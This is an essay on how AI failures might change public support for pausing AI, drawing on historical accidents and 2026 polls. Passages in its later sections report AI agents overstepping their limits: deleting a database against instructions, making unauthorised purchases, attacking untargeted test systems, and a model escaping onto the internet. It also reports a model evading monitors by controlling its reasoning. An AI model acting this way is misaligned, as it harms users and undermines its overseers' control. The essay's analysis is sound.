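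People's view of the cause probably mattered as well. A year after the explosion, YouGov found that 64% saw it as an unusual accident rather than the inevitable result of offshore drilling. Even in May 2010, with oil still escaping, Gallup found that only 19% of Americans opposed all drilling in coastal waters. AI companies have warned that worse failures could follow, which makes it harder for them to call a break-in a freak accident.

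### Self-driving cars after the Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. AAA, the American motoring organisation, was already asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
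| April 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| 2024, after the Cruise suspension | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

Fear of self-driving cars rose by 10 points between December 2017 and April 2018. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) linked the rise to the crash and other recent incidents. For the April survey, AAA interviewed 1,014 people by telephone on 5–8 April, with a margin of error of 4 points, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*. If the December survey was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is 5.7 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. Fear rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%.

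But December 2017 is a misleading baseline. The Christian Science Monitor reported that 75% of drivers were afraid in 2016 (*Study*) and 78% in early 2017 (*Self-driving cars still seem scary to most Americans*), before any self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Fear in April 2018, after the crash, was lower than in early 2017 and almost exactly equal to the 72% average of the three surveys before the crash. The crash may have reversed a real fall in fear, or December's figure may have been unusually low for some other reason.

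The effect of the Uber crash is also hard to separate from that of other events. The driver of a Tesla Model X died in a crash in California the same month, and General Motors had reported six crashes involving its self-driving vehicles the previous autumn (Insurance Journal, 2018). Each incident could have made the others seem more serious, as several break-ins by AI agents might.

Fear of self-driving cars had hardly eased a year later, when it was still at 71%, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*. Support for drilling, by contrast, was already recovering four months after its low point. Rising fuel prices gave drivers a reason to want more oil, but they gained nothing from changing their minds about self-driving cars, which few of them could use.

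Uber halted its tests after Herzberg's death, but other companies carried on, according to headlines in GearBrain's *Fear of autonomous cars is growing among US adults*. Similarly, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were temporary, followed failures of its own systems, and did not require its competitors to stop.

### From Cruise to today's robotaxis

Fear of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, the largest rise in the AAA series, though no single famous crash explains it. *AAA Survey Finds Fear of Self-Driving Cars Is Increasing* (Hope, 2023) gives the sample size as 949. AAA's director of automotive research had not expected such a large change, according to WTOP's *AAA* (2023). He suggested that a possible cause was several well-publicised crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on partly automated systems. If he is right, people judged fully self-driving cars by the failures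 of less capable systems, which is a form of spillover.

A much more visible failure followed that autumn. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company then stopped its driverless service nationwide. Yet AAA's next survey found 66% of respondents afraid of self-driving cars, down from 68%. Given sampling error, fear could actually have risen by 3 or 4 points, but a jump like the one in 2018 is very unlikely. People prone to fear self-driving cars may already have been afraid before the crash.

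By January 2025, fear had fallen to 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). This looks like a clear improvement on the 78% of early 2017, but people had become less certain rather than more trusting. In 2017, 19% of drivers would have trusted a self-driving car and 4% were unsure. In 2025, 13% would have trusted one and 26% were unsure, InsideEVs reported. Among people with an opinion, the share who were afraid was therefore

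$$\frac{78}{78+19} \approx 80\% \quad \text{in 2017 and} \quad \frac{61}{61+13} \approx 82\% \quad \text{in 2025.}$$

AAA had also switched from telephone interviews to a survey panel of 888 people, and respondents may find it easier to choose "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer.

In the 2025 survey, 74% of drivers knew about robotaxis, but 53% said they would not choose to ride in one, according to Kelley Blue Book. The research firm J.D. Power's index of confidence in automated vehicles was 39 out of 100 in 2026, the same as two years earlier, although the share of people who could correctly define full automation had risen from 43% to 58% (Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026)).

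*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and private self-driving cars but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, so they did not turn against automation in general. Drivers also came to prefer partial automation, in which the car steers and brakes but a person has to supervise. Similarly, in the forecasting experiments on algorithm aversion, people accepted an imperfect model once they could adjust its answers.

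AAA mostly asks people about riding in self-driving cars, and its closest question to policy is about what carmakers should prioritize. In 2025 only 13% wanted them to concentrate on self-driving technology, down from 18% in 2022, while 78% preferred better safety systems. Companies still kept expanding their robotaxi services, and widespread fear of self-driving cars did not amount to a political demand to halt them.

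### Support for the space shuttle after Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven in front of a large television audience. Yet 80% of Americans in a Gallup poll wanted shuttle flights to continue, and 69% wanted civilians to take part in future missions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Many doubted NASA, though, with only 38% expressing a great deal of confidence in it and 19% little or none.

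That poll has no earlier figure to compare it with. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) allows a better comparison. It collects poll answers from 1981 to 1996 on whether the shuttle was a good investment, including one poll from October 1985 and several from the first half of 1986. Launius concludes that the public consistently thought it was. The questions came from several pollsters, so small changes between polls mean little, but a collapse in support would have been obvious.

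Slovic's institute lists the Challenger disaster among the accidents with high signal value. If people did take it as a warning, it made them want a safer shuttle rather than no shuttle. The risk fell mainly on astronauts who had accepted it, and most Americans valued something about the flights, even if only national pride. People would probably be less tolerant of an AI failure that threatened those who had never agreed to the risk.

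After the shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, killing another seven astronauts, Gallup (2003) found that 82% of respondents wanted the crewed programme to continue and 15% did not. Jon Miller, who studies public attitudes towards science, said the second loss shocked people less because they already knew that spacecraft sometimes fail catastrophically (WUSF (2011)). His explanation supports the pessimists who expect people to get used to AI failures. But the two shuttle accidents were 17 years apart, whereas several AI companies disclosed break-ins within a few months of one another.

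NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger while a presidential commission investigated and engineers redesigned parts of it, according to *Space Shuttle Challenger disaster*, an archived Wikipedia article. The halt was compatible with public opinion, since someone who wants a programme to continue can still want it fixed first. But it did not require a public campaign against the shuttle. Officials changed their behaviour most. Humphlett and Smith told Congress in *Space Policy* (June 1987) that it was paying more attention to space than at any time since the Apollo programme began.

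### Genetics: restraint without an accident

In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Nobody had fallen ill, and the public had barely heard of the technique. Scientists complied for about seven months, until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the estimated risk.

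The scientists' caution then alarmed some of the public. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for such experiments, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium. It also set up a panel of residents, who heard from scientists on both sides and recommended letting the research go ahead under somewhat stricter rules. Expert warnings can lead the public to demand restraint before anything has gone wrong. The calls for an AI slowdown in September 2026 may have had the same effect. Judging by the Cambridge panel, this demand can soften once people study the details and believe that someone is supervising the work.

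In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. This failure was a deliberate act rather than a loss of control over the technique, since he had ignored a wide consensus that it was too early to use gene editing to create a pregnancy. Within days the Chinese authorities ordered him to stop, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Prominent scientists, including Berg, called in March 2019 for a worldwide moratorium on creating gene-edited children. No binding agreement followed, although many countries already prohibited the practice.

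In both cases specialists asked for restraint without waiting for public opinion, but these cases make restraint in AI look easier than it is. In 1974 the researchers who wanted a pause were largely the ones who would have done the experiments, and most of them worked at universities and relied on public grants. They lost some time by waiting. A frontier AI company that waits could lose customers and investors to a competitor, which is one reason the 2023 pause letter failed where Berg's letter had succeeded.

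### Who imposed the pauses

The table compares the cases, with Three Mile Island representing nuclear power. A dash means that no change in opinion could have led to the restraint, because the restraint came before any accident or within days of the news.

| Case | Opinion beforehand | Change | Recovery | Pause | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | – | – | – | About seven months, on some experiments | Scientists themselves |
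| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Supporters of new nuclear plants ahead by 26 points | Lead fell to 1 point | About half the lost lead in nine months | About a year, on new operating licences | Federal regulator |
| Challenger, 1986 | Most thought the shuttle a good investment | Little or none | None needed | 32 months, on shuttle flights | NASA |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 63% for more offshore drilling | Down 19 points | About two-thirds in nine months | About five months, on deepwater drilling | Obama administration |
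| Uber crash, 2018 | 63% afraid to ride | Up 10 points | Almost none in a year | One company's tests | Uber |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | – | – | – | One scientist's work; no worldwide moratorium | Chinese authorities |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | 68% afraid to ride | Down 2 points, possibly chance | None needed | One company's service | California regulator, then Cruise |

The size of the change in opinion does not predict the length of the pause. The longest pause followed the accident that changed opinion least. The Obama administration stopped deepwater drilling in May 2010. That month, Americans still favoured more offshore drilling by 50% to 46%, according to Gallup. When the administration lifted the ban in October, support was still 12 points below its level before the spill.

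Experts and regulators could act quickly because they already had the authority. NASA ran the shuttle, the federal government controlled drilling in the Gulf, and California had issued Cruise's permits. Companies don't need a license from any American regulator to train a frontier model, so for now a pause must come from the companies themselves or from a new law. Public opinion may matter more for AI than it did in these cases, because Congress would first have to create the authority to act. The Sanders-Casar bill would create it.

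Public opinion affected what happened after officials acted. Opponents of the drilling moratorium used a poll against it in Congress, and robotaxi companies have to find passengers in a public that is mostly afraid of self-driving cars. If a government paused AI development after a failure and public alarm faded as quickly as it did after the oil spill, the government's hardest task might be keeping the pause in place for more than a few months.

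### The bias towards famous accidents

Researchers usually study accidents that became famous, and some became famous because the public reacted strongly. In a hypothetical set of 100 serious accidents, ten change opinion by 15 points and the other 90 have no effect, so the average change is 1.5 points. If historians remember 12 of them, including all ten that changed opinion, the average change among those 12 is 12.5 points. People who expect an AI failure to transform public opinion may be generalising from a similarly selective list.

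Including Challenger and Cruise reduces the bias but does not remove it, because both were front-page news and pollsters don't ask about accidents that nobody noticed. Pollsters also tend to start asking about a technology once it is in trouble, which leaves no earlier figure for comparison, and they tend to stop when interest fades, which makes recovery hard to measure.

An annual index of how much environmental protection Americans wanted from 1974 to 2011 allows a partial test of whether accidents change opinion, because it includes years without a disaster. Other things being equal, the index rose by about 2.5 points, or half a standard deviation, in years with a major pollution incident. It rose by more, about 3.5 points, when a Republican president replaced a Democrat. Gradual changes in measured pollution had no comparable effect.

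The best protection against this bias is a survey repeated every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A researcher who started with famous crashes would compare AAA's figures for December 2017 and April 2018 and find a clear effect. They would have no reason to look at 2022 and 2023, when fear rose even more, or to notice that fear did not rise after the Cruise crash.

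## Why more capable AI could weaken the effect or strengthen it

As AI becomes more capable, it is probably true both that everyday errors become less likely to raise support for a pause and that control failures become more likely to raise it. Some evidence supports both claims, but nobody has measured whether a single failure moves opinion more or less as AI improves. In polls, Americans reported using AI more in 2026 than in 2025 and trusting it about as little, and they were more likely to say it does more harm than good.

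### How better AI could weaken the effect

More capable AI could weaken the effect. As models make fewer everyday errors, people may come to rely on them and benefit more from them, so they would have more to lose if development stopped. The remaining errors would be harder to notice, so fewer of them would damage trust. When a failure did reach the news, people would weigh it against months of good experience.

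In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking its answers. If companies made AI reliable, they would remove that concern.

### Are everyday errors becoming rarer?

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate, or how often a model presents something false as fact, fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. It adds that these are OpenAI's own figures and that nobody had independently reproduced them when the model came out.

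The flagged conversations are unusually hard, so they reveal little about error rates in ordinary use. They may also make the new model look better than it is. If some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test includes questions that Sol had already got wrong, and almost any other model would look better than Sol on them.

Earlier progress was uneven. According to AIGazine's account of OpenAI's figures, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made major errors in 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% of responses, respectively, to prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. At 5.8%, someone who asks ten questions a day would get about four such answers a week. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model in ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Claimer's *Public evidence library*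 cautions that such results depend heavily on the company's choice of prompts.

Agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of only answering questions, have become more accurate without becoming much more dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer service tasks such as refunds and cancellations, five times each. One of the measures was consistency,

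$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. The researchers combined consistency with how well agents coped with disruption and how well they judged their own success. Over the two years, this overall reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the other tasks.

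There is reasonable evidence that chatbots now make fewer factual errors, though most of it comes from the company that sells them. People who give an agent the same task twice still can't count on getting the same result.

### Habit, benefit and the cost of stopping

The share of American adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in July 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

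It is less clear how many people use AI habitually. Rutgers found that 27% used AI every day. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% said in summer 2026 that they used it almost every day. The questions differ, and Rutgers did not draw a random sample, so its online respondents may use AI more than most people do. In the Annenberg surveys, near-daily use fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in the summer, while the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Most respondents took both surveys, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the changes. Among adults under 30, near-daily use fell from 25% to 14%, perhaps because students had no coursework in the summer.

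Many people still find AI of little use. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll from early March 2026, 47% of voters called AI useful in their daily lives, but only 12% called it very useful and 29% called it not useful at all.

People who need AI for work may have the most to lose from a pause. Rutgers found that 44% of employed adults used it in their jobs and 31% said their job required it. But they would keep their current tools during a pause and lose only the improvements from the next models. Better AI could even make that loss smaller, since someone whose chatbot already does what they need has less reason to want a new one. Politico's pollster gave respondents much the same reason for a pause, and about half chose it.

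### Errors that users miss

A model can be more accurate than others and still hallucinate often. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, but its hallucination rate was 86%, according to Developments Today's *A stronger model with an old problem still attached*. This means that of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 86% instead of declining to answer.

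Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60% of a set of hard questions correctly and answers 86% of the rest incorrectly instead of declining to answer. It would be wrong on about 34% of the whole set. A model that answers half the questions correctly and declines to answer half of the rest would be wrong on 25%. The more capable model would mislead people more often on hard questions, and people would be less suspicious of it because it does well on easy ones.

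Users may also check less as a tool improves. If an old model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a user checks 90 of every 100, the user misses one error on average. If a better model gets 3% wrong and the user checks only 20 of every 100, the user misses 2.4 errors on average. The user trusts the better model more but acts on more false information.

An unnoticed error can't reduce trust until it causes trouble, and by then it may have harmed a user. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 20% of Americans said they had used AI for medical advice.

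Everyday errors may have lost much of their power to shock simply because people expect them. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 53.3% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, 74.4% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong, and 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate". This supports the weakening argument, but familiarity with errors would weaken the effect even if errors were not becoming rarer.

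### How more capable agents could strengthen it

A chatbot that invents a refund policy misleads a customer, but an agent with access to the company's accounts can also pay the refund. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. People can understand what went wrong in both cases without technical knowledge.

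More capable AI could strengthen the effect if such failures become rarer per task but the remaining ones do more damage and make bigger news. There is good evidence that they are becoming rarer. In the customer service tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were minor or moderate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. But Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters, such as a catastrophe caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

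OpenAI's tests show a similar decline. The company put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then counted outcomes the user had not wanted. The figures below are for agents under OpenAI's default policy of asking before taking certain actions. The rates in some rows are higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each one only on tasks where that outcome was possible.

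| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 8.4% | 1.4% |

These tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. The overall rate fell more without the policy, from 18.8% to 3.4%. Much of the improvement from one model to the next would therefore be invisible to users, because the policy was already preventing many of Sol's mistakes.

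At the same time, the worst harm a model could do increased. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. But it seems far less inclined to misuse this ability. On the hardest problems in a test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, Sol attacked parts of the test system that were not its target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

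OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in this test does not prove that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. Less than three weeks after Astra's release, another OpenAI model got onto the internet and triggered the company's second training pause. One such incident can affect public opinion more than many good test results, especially if people conclude that a stronger model would have got further.

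### A simple model of reported failures

The number of failures that people can read about depends on three things:

$$\text{expected reported failures} = N \times f \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $f$ the share of uses that fail and $r$ the chance that a failure is reported.

Suppose people give agents 100 million tasks a month, one task in a million goes seriously wrong, and journalists report one serious failure in ten. That makes 100 serious failures and 10 reports a month. If use then grows fourfold and the failure rate falls to a third of its earlier level, there are about 133 serious failures and 13 reports a month. The public would see about a third more reports of failure even though agents had become more reliable.

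The number of failures rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the rate of unwanted outcomes fell by a factor of about 2.7. If people gave agents four times as many tasks of that kind, the number of unwanted outcomes would rise by about 50%.

The weakening argument may work better for chatbots than for agents. The hallucination rate that The Next Web reports fell by a factor of 2.9, while AP-NORC's figure for daily chatbot users grew by a factor of 1.8. Total errors would therefore have fallen unless each user also asked at least 1.6 times as many questions. This comparison is loose, since the first figure covers one change of model and the second covers two years.

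The chance that a failure is reported, $r$, will also change. Someone has to detect the failure and disclose it, and journalists have to think it worth covering. Familiar errors lose their news value, which lowers $r$. If $r$ halved in the fourfold example, reports would fall by a third instead of rising by a third. Serious failures get more coverage, which raises $r$. If $r$ doubled, reports would rise to 2.7 times their original number.

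More capable AI could also have failures that are harder to detect. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and this should catch more failures.

Users and news audiences see different parts of this model. A user whose agent books 50 trips correctly and one incorrectly has seen all 51 results, so it makes sense for them to judge AI by its failure rate. Journalists don't report correct bookings, so people who know AI from the news see only its failures. In the fourfold example, users have good reason to trust AI more, while news audiences have understandable reasons to fear it more.

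People who use AI heavily also tend to hear more about it. In the summer Annenberg survey, 91% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of people who had not used it in the past month. Someone can therefore find their own assistant dependable and still hear about break-ins involving AI.

### More use without more trust

Quinnipiac University asked Americans the same questions about AI use, trust and expected harm in April 2025 and March 2026. The table compares the results from the two surveys, using figures from Quinnipiac University (2026).

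| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Had never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Trusted AI information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Hardly ever trusted it | 24% | 27% |
| Expected more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Expected fewer jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Thought government was doing too little to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

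The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier poll was about as precise, changes of less than about 5 points could be due to chance. Trust therefore stayed about level, while the rises in expected harm and job losses are too large to be explained by sampling error. Part of the rise in expected harm came from people who previously had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting harm rose from 54% to 62%.

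Trust in AI should have risen if fewer errors and more use were increasing it, and fallen if failures were reducing it. The two effects could have cancelled out. The new users may also have been sceptics who started using AI because a school or employer expected it, and who kept the average down.

Accuracy may matter less than either argument assumes. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both a human and AI to read them, and 3% wanted only AI. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Many people would evidently want a human in charge even if AI made fewer errors.

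Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that people can notice AI improving without warming to it. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI performed worse than people fell by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. The share who thought AI does more harm than good was almost the same in 2026 (39%) as in 2023 (40%), though it had dropped to 31% by 2025. The rise since 2025 doesn't show that greater respect for AI's abilities turned people against it, because it only returned the share to about its 2023 level.

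### Good for me, bad for society

Benefiting from AI does not seem to determine whether people think it is good for society. In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 50% said AI was good for them and 42% said it was good for society (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), so at least 8% thought it helped them but not society. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 2025 poll that also found a gap. About two in five expected AI to hurt society more than help it, while people were more divided about its effect on themselves.

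The survey by Eom and colleagues suggests that the gap arises because people think AI puts them in less danger than others, not because they expect to benefit more. Nearly half of respondents (48.6%) saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% saw it as that risky for themselves. Expected benefits were almost identical, at 25.5% for society and 25.3% for themselves. A good experience with a chatbot may strengthen people's belief that they are in less danger without reassuring anyone about a break-in at a hospital or a bank.

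In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many job losses and 33% for human extinction. The break-ins may have raised concern about hacking, but there is no earlier figure for the same question, and people worried about hackers long before they worried about AI agents.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* gives some evidence that fear of AI is not growing. When voters described AI in their own words in June 2026, 10% said they were afraid of it or called it dangerous, down from 16% in 2023. The poll predates the Hugging Face break-in, so repeating the question would be useful. The question also captures only what comes to mind first. When Fox News asked directly a few months earlier, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

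### Users and non-users

In summer 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the United States to be negative, according to the Annenberg survey. The figure was 40% among light users and 29% among heavy users, who used it many times a month or almost every day. The 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Heavy users supported regulation almost as much as everyone else, though. Among heavy users, 63% said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of non-users, and those differences could be due to chance. Rutgers likewise found little difference in worry, with 48% of daily users worried about AI compared with half of all adults. Daily users were 27% of the sample, so about 51% of everyone else was worried.

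None of this shows that using AI makes people more hopeful, because those who expect it to ruin the country have a good reason to avoid it. The mix of users also changes as AI spreads. Suppose half of adults use AI, and 30% of users worry about it, compared with 60% of non-users. If another 22% of adults start using it and 60% of them still worry, the share of users who worry rises from 30% to 39%, although nobody has changed their mind.

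Familiarity may increase both hope and concern. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 40% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI thought it would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 22% of those who knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very concerned about AI (50% to 31%). However, self-reported knowledge is a weak measure. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they judged only 49% of 12 statements about it correctly, compared with 48% for adults in general.

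An experiment could separate the effect of using AI from the choice to use it. Researchers could recruit people who rarely use AI, give a random half free access and some training, and six months later show everyone the same report of a break-in. If the weakening argument is right, the report should raise support for a pause less among those given access.

### Capability rose while support fell

Jones's daily survey shows that support for further AI development fell from 2025 to 2026, even as models became more capable and more people used them. This contradicts the simplest version of the weakening argument, which predicts that people will stop wanting to restrain AI as it gets better. Similarly, most drivers were still afraid to ride in self-driving cars after years of technical progress.

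This record does not refute the more careful version, which is about how strongly people react to a given failure. Support for AI could fall for other reasons, such as its environmental impact, even while each failure mattered less. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about that impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between the two Annenberg surveys, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise.

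Nor does the fall in support prove that more capable AI makes failures more alarming, since it began well before the 2026 break-ins.

Both arguments also leave out the possibility that AI alarms people by succeeding. In the Gallup survey, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, and among adults under 30 it rose by 13 points. A model that makes fewer mistakes could more easily replace workers in those jobs. If fear of losing work caused much of the fall in support, demand for a slowdown could keep growing even if AI companies eliminated most everyday errors and avoided another break-in.
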